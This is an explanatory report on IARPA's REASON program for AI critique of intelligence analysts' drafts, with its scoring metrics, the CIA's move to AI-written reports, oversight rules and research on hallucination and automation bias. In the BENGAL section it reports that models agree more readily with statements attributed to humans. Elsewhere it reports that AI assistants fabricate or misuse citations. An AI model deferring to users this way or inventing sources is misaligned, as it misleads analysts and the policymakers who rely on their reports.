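# IARPA's REASON program and large language models in intelligence analysis: promise and risks

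## What REASON set out to build and how it was to be tested

REASON (Rapid Explanation, Analysis and Sourcing Online) is a US research program to build software that reads an intelligence analyst's draft report and comments on its evidence and reasoning. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the 18 US government organizations that make up the intelligence community, sponsors the program. IARPA and the Army Research Office issued a call for bids in March 2023 (Cooper, 2023, *IARPA Army Issue BAA on Intelligence Analysis Report Program*).

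The software would leave the writing to the analyst. This choice rests on an idea that is hard to test, that a machine's mistakes do less harm when it comments on a person's argument than when it makes the argument itself.

### Analytic reports and the rules for writing them

An analytic report answers an intelligence question, such as whether one country is about to invade another, by giving judgments and the evidence and reasoning for them. The writer can rarely be certain and the reader often has no time to check the sources, so the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, sets rules for how analysts write. The main set is Intelligence Community Directive 203, which dates from 2007. The director approved revised versions in January 2015 and June 2023, according to the intelligence community's public page *IC Analytic Standards*.

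The directive, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysts to be objective, timely and independent of political considerations, and to draw on all available sources. It adds nine "tradecraft standards" for their reports. An analyst who writes "likely" must mean a probability of 55 to 80 percent, and "very likely" means 80 to 95 percent. Confidence, unlike likelihood, describes how solid the basis for a judgment is, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and an analyst may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Other standards require analysts to state the assumptions their arguments depend on, assess plausible alternative explanations, and acknowledge significant information that goes against their judgments.

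A companion rule, Directive 206 (*Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*), governs citations. It requires a numbered endnote for each judgment that depends on a source, with the originator, the date and an identifier exact enough for a reader to find the original. Analysts also describe factors that affect a source's credibility, such as its access, its motives and the chance of deception. ODNI strongly encourages a summary of the strengths and weaknesses of the sources as a whole.

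### Why IARPA wanted a critic

IARPA's public explanation of the program, *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023), uses the Curveball intelligence failure as its example. A presidential commission found in 2005 that nearly everything the agencies believed about mobile biological weapons plants in Iraq came from a single informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. Analysts discounted or ignored contrary evidence, and nobody told policymakers about the signs of fabrication.

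The case fits the program only in part. A tool that looks for contrary evidence helps analysts who have not seen that evidence, but it helps less if they have seen and dismissed it, and not at all if doubts about an informant never reach the files it searches. Curveball was above all a failure to judge a source. When a bidder asked whether the software should assess how trustworthy a source is, IARPA replied, in its April 2023 list of 168 questions and answers for bidders, that such assessments might apply to parts of the work, and it deferred the details until the program began.

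Steven Rieber, the program manager, had a more everyday motive, which was analysts' lack of time. He has a doctorate in analytic philosophy, taught at a university and joined ODNI after the attacks of September 11, 2001. There he trained analysts in structured analytic techniques, which are step-by-step procedures for testing an argument, such as setting out rival hypotheses and checking each piece of evidence against all of them. In DefenseScoop's *IARPA to develop novel AI that automatically generates tips to improve intel*, he recalled noticing, and hearing from analysts, that the techniques often took more time and effort than busy people could spare.

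The formal notice to bidders, available as SAM Daily's *Broad Agency Announcement (BAA) for Rapid Explanation, Analysis and Sourcing Online (REASON)Program* (2023), gives the same reason for the limited use of many of these techniques. REASON's comments, by contrast, would appear with no extra effort from the analyst, but reading them and checking the evidence behind them would still take effort. None of the scores that IARPA described in its answers to bidders measures that effort.

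### Three tasks

IARPA divided the work into three task areas and required every bidder to take on all of them. It defined evidence as information that supports or opposes a judgment, and reasoning as the stated justification for the judgment. It considered reasoning weak if it fails to substantiate the judgment or contains logical flaws.

The system's first task is to search a large body of documents for relevant evidence that the draft does not cite, including evidence that contradicts it. In its answers to bidders, IARPA set a maximum of eight items per report, ranked by importance, and asked for specific parts of documents instead of whole ones. The system need not explain its choices at this stage. If it finds nothing worth adding, it should report that.

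For the second task, the system identifies a combined total of up to eight strengths and weaknesses in the draft's reasoning. It has to distinguish well-reasoned arguments from those that are only well written or persuasive. A bidder suggested that eight weaknesses might be more useful, since the strengths are already in the report. IARPA replied that it would score strengths and weaknesses alike, and that deciding which points to show the analyst was part of the third task.

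The third task is to turn the results into comments that an analyst can use. A comment that recommends a piece of evidence should explain why. The comments appear inside a word processor, and IARPA told bidders to plan for an add-in to Microsoft Word 365. An analyst could ask for comments, revise the draft and ask again.

Rieber gave DefenseScoop what he called a stylized example of how an analyst might use the software. An analyst finishes a draft, believes that it covers everything and presses a button. The comments that come back include evidence against the draft's main claim, from a report whose relevance the analyst had missed. After reading it, the analyst lowers the confidence level of the judgment. As the example shows, the software is meant to find evidence, while the analyst decides how much weight to give it and whether to change the text.

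IARPA's *REASON*, the program's official page, compares the tool to an automated grammar checker. The comparison describes well how the tool fits into a working day, but, as Rieber acknowledged, it understates the difficulty of the problem, because grammar has formal rules and real-life reasoning about complex issues does not. The tool's suggestions also take longer to check than grammar corrections, which most writers can verify at a glance. To see whether a document from six years ago really undermines a judgment, an analyst has to read it.

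### How the evidence score works

IARPA assigned the testing to an independent team. Each test cycle would use a new set of about 25 problems for each task area, the same for every system. Developers would get five worked examples in advance. The problems used draft reports on political, military, economic and other topics, which the testers had written to resemble those of real analysts. IARPA promised a corpus to stand in for secret files, with at least 25 years of output from at least 20 major news outlets and public documents similar to analytic reports.

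Scoring the first task is a ranking problem, much like grading a search engine. While preparing a problem, the testers search the corpus by hand for evidence that the draft lacks. Each system then submits its list. Raters check whether each item repeats what the draft cites, judge how relevant it is, and assign it to a category. For a draft about a possible invasion, the categories might include troop movements, public statements by leaders and earlier cases of the same kind. The testers then combine their own finds with those of all the systems and assemble the best possible list from them. A system's score is the value of its list divided by the value of this ideal list.

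IARPA calls the measure anDCG. DCG stands for discounted cumulative gain, a standard family of measures in search engine research. These measures add up the relevance, or "gain", of each item in a list, and discount an item more the further down it appears. In REASON's version, an item also loses value if it repeats a category that the list has already covered.

IARPA left the exact formula to a later test plan, so this calculation is only an illustration. It uses the usual logarithmic discount, which divides each item's value by the base-2 logarithm of one more than its position. Suppose a system returns three equally relevant items. The first two concern troop movements (category A) and the third is a leader's statement (category B). An item that repeats a category counts half. The best order would be A, B, A, because it puts the new category ahead of the repeated one.

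| Position | Weight of position | System's list: A, A, B | Ideal list: A, B, A | Third item irrelevant: A, A, – |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Total | | 1.82 | 1.88 | 1.32 |
| Share of ideal | | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

Putting the right items in a slightly wrong order lowers the system's score by 3 percent. If the third item is irrelevant, while the leader's statement is still in the pool for others to find, the score falls to 0.70. The measure therefore rewards a system mainly for finding a range of relevant evidence and only a little for ordering it well.

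The ideal list behind such a score contains only items that the testers or one of the systems found, so missing a decisive document doesn't lower a system's score if everyone else missed it too. In the usual form of the measure, an irrelevant item also doesn't reduce the score. A system that lists three good items followed by five useless ones therefore scores the same as a system that stops after the three good ones, although the second is plainly better for an analyst with a deadline. One bidder asked how the score would handle reports for which fewer than eight useful items exist, and IARPA deferred the answer to the start of the program.

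### Scoring the reasoning, the comments and the finished reports

Padding is riskier in the second task, because its main measure, F1, does penalize wrong answers. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. Precision is the share of a system's points that are valid, and recall is the share of all valid points that the system found. Suppose a draft has ten real strengths and weaknesses in total, and a system lists eight points, six of them valid. Its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.60 and its F1 is 0.67.

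A bidder pointed out that testers can plant some flaws in a draft, but that any report will contain many more strengths and weaknesses than the planted ones. A system could therefore lose marks for finding valid points that the testers had not listed. IARPA answered that it would not penalize such points. This is fair to the developers, but it makes the score depend on whether raters can recognize valid points they had not thought of themselves.

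The third task depends even more on human judgment. Raters would assess whether comments were correct, appropriate and clear, but IARPA left the exact method to the test plan. One bidder asked for earlier research that had used such a score, and IARPA pointed to the guidelines still to come. Others complained that they could not propose a credible design without knowing how the testers would grade it, and asked for a later deadline, which IARPA refused.

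Each phase would end with what IARPA called a final exam, the only test in which people would use the software. Participants would work alone to write analytic reports, and raters would grade the reports on six of the nine tradecraft standards: sourcing, uncertainty, assumptions, alternatives, logic and accuracy. They would not grade relevance to the customer, the explanation of changes from earlier judgments, or visual material. ODNI defines accuracy as making the most accurate judgment that the available information allows, and stating it clearly. A rater can therefore grade a report's accuracy before anyone knows whether its judgment will come true.

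This test comes closest to measuring what matters, because it grades the finished report. Even if a system found excellent evidence and wrote clear comments, analysts might ignore them or accept the bad ones along with the good. But the average grade could rise while a few reports got worse because their writers had followed a mistaken comment, and readers would need the individual scores to notice. The exam was also narrower in purpose than the idea behind the program. One bidder assumed that the testers would compare people who had the software with a control group, and IARPA did not mention a further set of reports written by software alone in its answers. Such an exam could show that software helps as a critic, but not that it is safer as a critic than as an author.

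### What the developers could use and see

Bidders wrote their proposals in the spring of 2023, just as large language models were drawing wide attention. These AI systems are trained on text and produce text in reply to a prompt. Several bidders asked whether they could build on ChatGPT or GPT-4, which OpenAI runs on its own computers. IARPA ruled that out for the tests because the tool would eventually handle secret drafts, which cannot be sent to a company's servers. Developers had to deliver the whole system as a sealed software package that could not contact anything outside the test environment. They could include open models such as GPT-J or Meta's LLaMA, or a commercial model, if they had the necessary rights and could put the model inside the package.

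Under a second rule, developers could train their systems on any suitable data, but in the tests the systems could cite only documents from the supplied corpus. This makes every citation checkable against the corpus. It also excludes comments about evidence not yet in hand, which analysts might value. One bidder offered software that would tell the analyst when a claim would be much stronger if someone could find proof of a particular fact. Intelligence agencies can act on such a hint by sending collectors to look for that proof. IARPA repeated that responses to the test problems could cite only the corpus.

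The strictest limit was on access to classified data. The developers' own work was all unclassified, but the testers would also run the systems on classified data, retraining them where necessary with scripts the developers supplied. The developers would never see this data, and IARPA would not disclose its size or contents. Afterwards they would receive only an unclassified summary of the results, even if they had staff with security clearances. A team whose system did well on newspaper articles but badly on intelligence reports would learn of the problem but have few ways to find its cause. The two kinds of text could well differ greatly, since news articles are finished prose for a general public, while a field report may be a fragment from an informant with motives of their own.

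### Timetable and public record

IARPA met prospective bidders on January 11, 2023, published the call on March 20 and accepted proposals until May 8. Rieber told DefenseScoop that the program would have two phases, of 24 and 18 months, and that IARPA would probably choose several teams with different approaches. IARPA confirmed to bidders that the second phase would immediately follow the first, for a total of three and a half years. If work began in the second half of 2023, the program would end in the first half of 2027.

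There is no public confirmation that it began then. An August 2026 copy of the official page lists the call as closed and describes the program's purpose in the future tense, but it lists no contractors or results. For an earlier program on reasoning, *Crowdsourcing Evidence, Argumentation, Thinking and Evaluation (CREATE)*, IARPA did name the prime contractors: George Mason University, Monash University, the University of Melbourne and Syracuse University. No contract awards, research papers or test scores from REASON appear to be public, nor does the test plan with the final formulas.

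The silence may mean that the program is still running, that it ended early, or that its results are secret. IARPA cautioned in January 2023 that success was not guaranteed. It has meanwhile turned to other work, and in April 2026 it released five new AI-focused programs meant to get new technology to the agencies faster (IARPA, 2026).

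## How agencies' use of AI has moved from assistant to author

While IARPA was planning software to comment on analysts' drafts, the agencies it serves began using large language models for other parts of analysts' work. By April 2026 the CIA had announced an intelligence report generated by AI, something REASON's program manager had thought was far in the future.

### Four roles

An AI system can contribute in four ways to a draft report that judges a country likely to close a strait to foreign shipping within six months. The system's mistakes do different kinds of damage in each.

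As a finder, the system searches the files for documents about the strait, such as notices of naval exercises. The analyst reads the results and discards any that are irrelevant. Failing to return a relevant document is a more serious error than returning an irrelevant one, because nobody knows the document is missing.

A language model used as a summarizer condenses sixty field reports into a page. Suppose one informant heard about the closure from a cousin in the navy, but the summary presents it as something the informant knew firsthand. The analyst can discover the mistake only by reading the original report, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary.

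A language model used as a critic reads an analyst's draft and comments on it. If the draft assesses whether a country will close a strait, the model might point out that the country exports its own oil through the strait, a reason against closing it that the draft omits. The analyst can check the point, then answer it or ignore it. A wrong comment may lead the analyst to abandon a sound judgment.

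When AI is the author, it selects the evidence, the word "likely" and the rest of the text. A person may still review the result, but may not have read the sixty field reports.

REASON both finds evidence and critiques analysts' drafts. In daily use, either task can blur into writing, since an analyst can paste a summary straight into a report, and a comment that proposes new wording already writes a small part of it.

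### Rieber's case for the critic

In an interview with DefenseScoop shortly before IARPA met bidders in January 2023, Steven Rieber argued for using AI to critique reports rather than write them. He said software that wrote whole reports would have to be "just about perfect" because national security decisions depend on them. Its comments could be less reliable, he argued, because an expert can use the good ones and discard the rest.

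In a hypothetical report with 20 factual claims, if the system writing it gets each claim right 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that none is false is 0.95 to the power of 20, or 36 percent. At 99 percent per claim, the chance is still only 82 percent. A system that critiques an analyst's report can be useful with much lower accuracy. If it makes eight comments, three-quarters of them right, and the analyst recognizes the two bad ones, the report gains six improvements and no new errors.

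This argument holds only if analysts do discard bad comments, which needs to be tested by experiment. Analysts who write their own draft have read the sources and formed a view before they see an AI's comments, while someone reviewing an AI's draft may be seeing the evidence for the first time. This difference matters even if, as a defender of AI authors could argue, striking out a false sentence is no harder than rejecting a false comment. The advantage of using AI as a critic rather than an author is therefore smallest when the AI's draft would be reviewed by an expert who knows the sources, and largest when the reviewer would be new to the subject or in a hurry.

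Human authors don't achieve near perfection, as the Curveball case showed. A fairer test would compare the software's error rate with that of experienced analysts on the same questions.

DefenseScoop asked Rieber whether REASON might be a step toward AI that writes full reports more accurately and faster than people do. He thought this was "still a long way off" because the most advanced writing software then available often made glaring errors, and it would have to compete with analysts who had worked on their topics for years. His remark about errors described the technology when ChatGPT was only weeks old, so it was bound to date quickly. His point about expertise may hold for longer, since some of what a veteran analyst knows was never written down. AI-written reports would disprove his forecast only if they were shown to match or beat those of experts.

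### From a chatbot to a written report

In 2023 the CIA announced a chatbot for finding and summarizing open-source material, such as news articles. The first large language models arrived on classified networks in 2024. This mattered more for analysis, because models on those networks can work on secret drafts.

On April 9, 2026, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, spoke at a conference of the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank. He said the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* describes the 300 projects as tests in areas such as data processing and translation, so the number does not measure how many tools analysts use every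 day.

Accounts disagree about how much of the report AI wrote. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes it as written with no human involvement, and The Decoder, drawing on Politico, calls it fully autonomous. SCSP, which hosted the conference, calls it "AI-assisted" in *AI+Intelligence Summit*. An attendee's blog post, Legal Tech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution* (2026), links the report to the Directorate of Operations, the part of the CIA that runs human sources. If that is right, it may have been a field report, which passes on what a source said, rather than an analytic report, which contains judgments. Turning an officer's notes into a field report is closer to summarizing than to judging how likely a country is to close a strait. The CIA does not appear to have said publicly what the report was about, which model generated it or how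 it was checked.

Ellis said the CIA intends to build AI "coworkers" into all its analytic platforms within two years. They would not do the analysts' thinking, he said, but would "help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts against tradecraft standards". Key judgments are a report's main conclusions, and sometimes the only part a busy official reads. Drafting them involves much of the thinking, so the distinction between helping with a draft and doing the thinking is hard to maintain.

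Comparing drafts with tradecraft standards is close to the job IARPA intended for REASON. But the CIA's AI coworker would both write drafts and check them. If it bases a judgment on a false assumption, it may overlook the assumption when it checks the draft, for the same reason it made the mistake. People would stay involved, according to Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*. Ellis expects that within a decade officers will manage teams of AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

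John Ratcliffe, the CIA's director, takes almost the opposite view of error from Rieber. In a speech on June 30, he said the agency would not "make perfect the enemy of good" and would "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct as we go" (Ratcliffe, 2026, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*). He reported nearly 400 technology purchases in six months, whereas a single large purchase had previously taken up to two years, plus at least nine months for a security review.

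Ratcliffe was speaking about technology in general, and he added that "only people can decide which path to follow". Still, correcting course works better for some of the four roles than for others. If a search tool misses documents, engineers can improve it next month, but by then a president may have acted on a finished report that was wrong.

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which serves the military, described a more gradual approach. In *Maj. Gen. Robert Kinney on DIA's AI Sprint, MCP Adoption*, Edwards (2026) reports that in August the agency was partway through a 90-day effort to build its first agency-wide AI platform and was preparing its chatbot, ChatDIA, to work with agents. Kinney, the agency's chief AI officer, wanted to pair agents with "legacy data" before moving on to specific missions. He thought the tradecraft of how agents interact with one another needed more work.

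### What the rules require

The community's main rule for these systems is ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence*, a directive that Avril Haines signed as Director of National Intelligence on January 17, 2025. Staff remain accountable for analysis that draws on AI, and they must be able to review, challenge, and reject or replace its findings "when appropriate". Rieber's argument assumes that analysts have this power, and the directive requires it. But an analyst who lacks the time or the sources to judge a finding can make little use of this power. The directive does not forbid AI to write reports, nor does it set different rules for AI that critiques analysis and AI that writes it.

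Agencies must also tell recipients, for instance with a watermark, when AI has "produced or substantially influenced" the data they receive, unless operational or security reasons prevent it. This covers a report that AI wrote, but it is less clear whether it covers one that AI only commented on, because the directive does not define "substantially". A comment could, for example, lead an analyst to change a report's most important wording from "very likely" to "likely".

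The directive also requires agencies to test and audit AI systems, enter each model in a central registry and give users a way to report problems. Where relevant, a system's design must help staff follow the rules on analytic standards and sourcing. Agencies may waive the minimum risk-management practices but must report each waiver within three days. A May 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that the directive only begins to fit AI into the tradecraft standards. It recommends that source descriptions cover the data that went into a system, the prompts and the reasons for choosing a particular model.

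On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded the 2024 memorandum from which the directive takes its impact assessments and minimum risk practices. The new memorandum directs agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay" and to update their policies to match. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets this as a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. Insurance Journal (2026) pointed out that the memorandum also leaves open how much human involvement the use of AI requires. No revised directive appears to be public.

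Some obligations survive a change of president because Congress wrote them into law. For example, the statute summarized in PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §3334m* requires the intelligence community's chief AI officer to set testing standards that depend on risk.

### What proponents hope for

Much of the case for adopting AI quickly is about competition with rivals. In a speech reported in Vanderbilt University's *AI is a strategic necessity in modern intelligence work, national security* (2025), Lakshmi Raman, the director of the CIA's AI office, called AI "a strategic necessity" and said adversaries recognize this too. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former CIA senior analyst, warns that without change the intelligence community could become "obsolete before it knows it".

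Two retired CIA executives described more everyday benefits at the conference, according to SCSP. They said AI can sort incoming data and search by meaning, which makes the volume of material manageable. One of them, Bruce Frost, stressed that it helps deliver credible assessments faster. The other, Wayne McCool, wanted analysts to experiment widely but without exposing "unrefined outputs" to policymakers, a position close to Rieber's. *Spycraft and Intelligence in the AI Era* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal, expresses hope for teams that combine AI's computing power with human judgment.

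The most ambitious hope is that AI will speed up the slow work of testing rival hypotheses. According to the article in The Cipher Brief, AI tools "can now test alternative hypotheses at scale". An analyst comparing 40 pieces of evidence with five explanations for a country's behavior in the strait has to make 200 separate judgments about whether they fit. Software could make those judgments in minutes, removing the burden that led Rieber to propose REASON.

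*The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), published in the same journal, warns that these models create "many convincing-but-wrong hypotheses" and that analysts may give too much weight to assessments that sound authoritative. If so, the analyst's work shifts from filling in the table to checking it, and an analyst who skips the check ends up with a result that looks more rigorous than it is.

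### What tests of models have found

Published tests, which used older models than the best now available, give these hopes only limited support. *LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents* (Yousuf, Defelice and colleagues, 2024) tested five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, on three exercises that are popular in analyst training and competitions. The models came out between late 2022 and mid-2024. In each exercise, the task is to uncover a plot from 41 to 111 field reports, many of them irrelevant.

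When the researchers gave the reports to a model directly, it tended to summarize them and miss the hidden connections, and the reports would not all fit into one prompt. The team then added a memory that attached each new report to the lines of investigation already open. With all the additions, the system's F1 scores for separating relevant from irrelevant reports were 0.81, 0.78 and 0.65 on the three exercises. By the usual definition of F1, marking every report as relevant would have scored 0.76, 0.74 and 0.59, so the system did little better than no filtering. Its stories also remained superficial, and Yousuf and colleagues judged the models "still inadequate" for supporting analysts. Current models can read far more text at once, which removes one of the main obstacles they described, and the result is now mostly of historical interest.

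A more recent test concerns time series, which are measurements recorded in time order, such as the number of ships passing through the strait each day. *Testing Time* (2025), from NSPDI, a national security institute at the University of Virginia, covers 13 models, all from October 2025 or earlier. The models had to judge whether a description fitted a series, pick the right description from several, and write one themselves. Text-only models did worst. Models that can also read images did best because they could recognize visual patterns, though they still made mistakes. Models built for time series fell in between.

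NSPDI also found that the models' judgments often became more convoluted and less reliable when they had more time to reason. The models had difficulty expressing uncertainty and documenting how they reached their conclusions, both of which the tradecraft standards require of every analyst. But describing a series of numbers is a small part of analysis, and a model that does it badly might still be good at critiquing an argument.

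Neither study compared reports that analysts wrote with and without AI, and the agencies have published no such comparison. Officials have announced only measures of activity, such as 300 projects and 400 purchases. At the conference, McCool proposed scalability and completeness as standards of success, but neither covers whether the judgments are right. The audits required by the directive could supply better evidence, but the directive guarantees only the agencies' own staff access to the results.

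## Invented sources, automation bias and overreliance

An AI system's mistake reaches a finished report only if a person lets it through. How often that happens depends partly on how easy the mistake is to spot, and some mistakes about sources are much easier to spot than others.

### Three errors with sources

Suppose a language model drafts the report on the possible closure of the strait. The draft cites an attaché's cable of March 3 about a minelaying exercise, but no such cable exists. This is a hallucinated source, and anyone who tries to look it up will find the error.

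A misused source is harder to spot than an invented one. Suppose the cable exists but describes the navy practicing clearing mines, and the draft cites it as evidence that the navy can lay them. A reviewer who looks up the reference finds a real document on the right subject and has to read it to see that it doesn't support the claim.

Omitted evidence leaves no trace in a draft. Suppose a draft accurately cites three cables but leaves out a fourth, which reports that a country's only minelayer is in dry dock. A reviewer will notice the omission only if they already know about the fourth cable or repeat the search.

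IARPA's rule that REASON's systems may cite only the supplied corpus prevents hallucinated sources. The systems can still misuse real sources, though this is easier to catch with the document at hand. The rule doesn't address omitted evidence, and for this error it matters most whether the AI critiques the draft or writes it. An AI critic that misses a relevant cable leaves the analyst's draft no worse than before, but if an AI author misses it, the reviewer may have no reason to look for it.

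Professionals do miss hallucinated sources. In one US lawsuit, Coomer v. Lindell, a federal judge sanctioned the attorneys. AIMultiple reports that a database kept by Damien Charlotin listed 1,598 cases of AI hallucination worldwide by June 9, 2026, and was growing by about eight a day. The count doesn't show how common the error is, because nobody knows how many documents lawyers and others wrote with AI and checked properly. AI assistants also misuse real sources. Voronoi cites tests by the European Broadcasting Union in which they misrepresented news content in 45 percent of cases. Those tests were done before December 2025, on older models than today's.

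### Retrieval-augmented generation and its limits

The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software first looks up relevant documents and a language model then writes its answer from them. The Next Wave's *AI Collaboration & Partnership* (2025), an issue of the National Security Agency's research journal, includes an article on adapting the method to intelligence analysis. The system that its researchers entered in a 2024 government competition worked roughly like this:

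1. Software cuts the documents into short segments. The competition used segments of ten sentences that overlapped by five, which turned nearly 11 million web pages into about 114 million segments.
2. When a question comes in, a search program picks out the segments that seem relevant. It can match words, or it can convert the question and the segments into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and look for segments whose numbers are close to the question's.
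3. A second program ranks the results more carefully, and a third removes repetitions.
4. The language model receives the question with up to 20 of the best segments and writes an answer of at most 400 words, with citations to the segments.

The search step largely determines the quality of the answer. The researchers had GPT-4o compare summaries based on keyword search with summaries based on search by meaning for 120 questions. It preferred search by meaning on 56 questions and keyword search on 22, and the other 42 were ties. GPT-4o tended to favor whichever summary came first, so the researchers showed it each pair in both orders and counted a win only if it chose the same summary both times.

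RAG works best when a single passage contains the answer. One of the team's prototypes could find the departure time of a flight to Denver, but such a system may fail to list every product mentioned in a large set of documents. It may also fail to connect person A with person C if one document links A to B, another links B to C, and the software processes them in separate batches. Newer models can process more text at once, which helps with the batch problem, but they still can't use a document that the search didn't find.

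A model also doesn't always stick to the material it is given. According to The Next Wave, the added context "does not necessarily reduce hallucinations". Its researchers focused on detecting them instead. Their software extracts the claims from a summary and from its sources, compares them, and marks in yellow any summary claim it can't trace to a source. It also shows which parts of the sources the summary left out. This display would expose some misused sources and some omissions, though only omissions from documents the search had found. The tool was a prototype, and the researchers were still analyzing its methods.

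The Air Force's 55th Wing posed the wider problem as an open research question in Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*. The wing's intelligence staff called RAG's ability to summarize everything the agencies know on a topic "too powerful a tool to ignore". But the same input can produce different outputs, and some sources may be entirely fabricated, which the staff said nobody would trust in a human analyst.

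### How often models guess

A model that lacks the answer to a question can decline to answer or guess. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, measures the tendency to guess with factual questions on subjects such as law, health and business. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that are not correct, including partial answers and refusals.

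The rates vary widely. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest, at 4 percent, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11 percent. Google was offering Carbon only to selected users when Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) appeared in late October. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at their maximum effort setting. Astra still ranked second among all models in the share of questions it answered correctly, so a model can answer many questions correctly and still often guess at the rest.

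A rate of 59 percent means that the model gave wrong answers to 59 percent of the questions it didn't answer correctly, not of all the questions. If a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and gives wrong answers to 236 of the other 400, its rate is 59 percent, but only about 24 percent of its responses are wrong.

These figures don't measure false citations either. The questions test what a model can recall, while a system like REASON has to represent the documents it is given correctly. How often a model guesses from memory may not predict how accurately it cites a cable it has been given. The figures are relevant to one of IARPA's requirements, that a system report when it finds no evidence worth adding. A model that tends to guess when it doesn't know an answer may well offer weak evidence instead of reporting that it found nothing useful.

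Artificial Analysis runs a legal test that comes closer to what an agency would need. Graders check work on 120 private tasks from the legal AI company Harvey against the source documents. Work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other criterion. The F1 measure that IARPA chose for comments on reasoning is more lenient because it counts a badly misleading comment as one invalid point, the same as a trivial one.

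### BENGAL

IARPA has a separate program on the weaknesses of language models, BENGAL (Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations), which Steven Rieber now manages too. The program's official page, *BENGAL*, lists three topics. One is detecting and reducing hallucinations without suppressing a model's plausible inferences. Another is preventing users from piecing together secrets from harmless facts, and making models "unlearn" sensitive information. The third is judging the quality of sources and extracting reliable information from biased or incomplete ones, which is similar to the problem analysts failed to solve in the Curveball case.

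The program has been slow to start. IARPA called for proposals in November 2023. Hansen (2024) reported that the agency had chosen the research teams and that the two-year effort had begun that year, but IARPA now gives 2026 as the start. The lead institutions are Carnegie Mellon, Columbia, IBM, the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Southern California, and Los Alamos National Laboratory helps test their software. Hansen also listed a fourth topic, on detecting bias and encouraging diverse analytical perspectives. That topic no longer appears on IARPA's page, although the tradecraft standards require analysts to consider alternatives.

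*CEDAR project aims to reduce LLM hallucinations* (Adams, 2026) reports early findings, without figures, from CEDAR, the project that Kathleen McKeown leads at Columbia with two professors at the University of Illinois. The researchers found that tracking how consistent a model's answers remain reveals uncertainty better than entropy, a standard measure of how widely a model's possible answers are spread. But no current method can detect a model that is confidently wrong at every "temperature", the setting that controls how random its answers are. If an agency attached a confidence score to each AI comment, the score would be least useful for these errors.

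The team also found that models are more likely to agree with earlier statements in a conversation if those statements are attributed to humans. An AI critic might likewise be too lenient with a draft it identifies as an analyst's work. But the finding comes from dialogue and may not apply to written reports.

### Automation bias and its opposite

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) quotes an older definition, in which people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Both definitions allow for the two kinds of error that *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes. An error of commission means following incorrect advice, and an error of omission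 means missing a problem that the system didn't flag.

Overreliance is the broader term. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) uses it for relying on language models beyond their warranted capabilities, by accepting wrong outputs or delegating decisions that a person should make. The opposite is underreliance, or ignoring good advice. False alarms are a common cause of underreliance, because an analyst who has read five pointless comments may not read the sixth.

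*From Text to Trust* (2025) defines overreliance as the share of the AI's wrong answers that a person agrees with, and underreliance as the share of its right answers that the person disagrees with. If an analyst receives 15 right comments and 5 wrong ones, and accepts 12 of the right ones and 3 of the wrong ones, overreliance is 60 percent and underreliance is 20 percent. An analyst who accepts every comment has no underreliance but 100 percent overreliance, so neither measure is very informative alone.

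An analyst who gives up a sound judgment because an AI critic made a wrong comment makes an error of commission. REASON's systems also have to name strengths, and this praise can mislead too, because an analyst who reads that an argument is well supported has less reason to look at it again.

Analysts can make errors of omission even if every comment from an AI critic is right. Suppose a draft has ten weaknesses, of which the analyst would find five by rereading it carefully and the critic finds four. If the analyst still rereads the draft carefully, and the two find weaknesses independently of each other, together they find seven on average. If the analyst assumes that whatever the critic didn't mention is sound and skips the rereading, the analyst learns of only four, and the report is worse than it would have been without the software. REASON's limit of eight points on the reasoning makes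 the absence of a comment even less informative, because the system may have dropped valid criticisms to stay within the limit.

An AI critic's advantage over an AI author is therefore smaller than Rieber's argument suggests, because a critic can make a report worse even when all its comments are correct.

### What experiments have found

No published trial appears to have tested an AI critic on intelligence analysts. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which people make decisions with AI advice.

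*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compared participants who answered questions alone with others who could adopt or reject an AI's suggestions. The suggestions raised accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the 46 questions the AI got right. On the 76 it got wrong, participants were 24.6 percent accurate with suggestions and 19.3 percent accurate without them, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

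Participants adopted the suggestion 77 percent of the time when it was right and 61 percent of the time when it was wrong, so they were only somewhat able to tell good advice from bad. If a critic made six right comments and two wrong ones, these rates would give a report between four and five improvements and about one new error. The report may still be better overall, depending on how serious the error is, but these rates suggest that analysts would not reliably discard bad comments.

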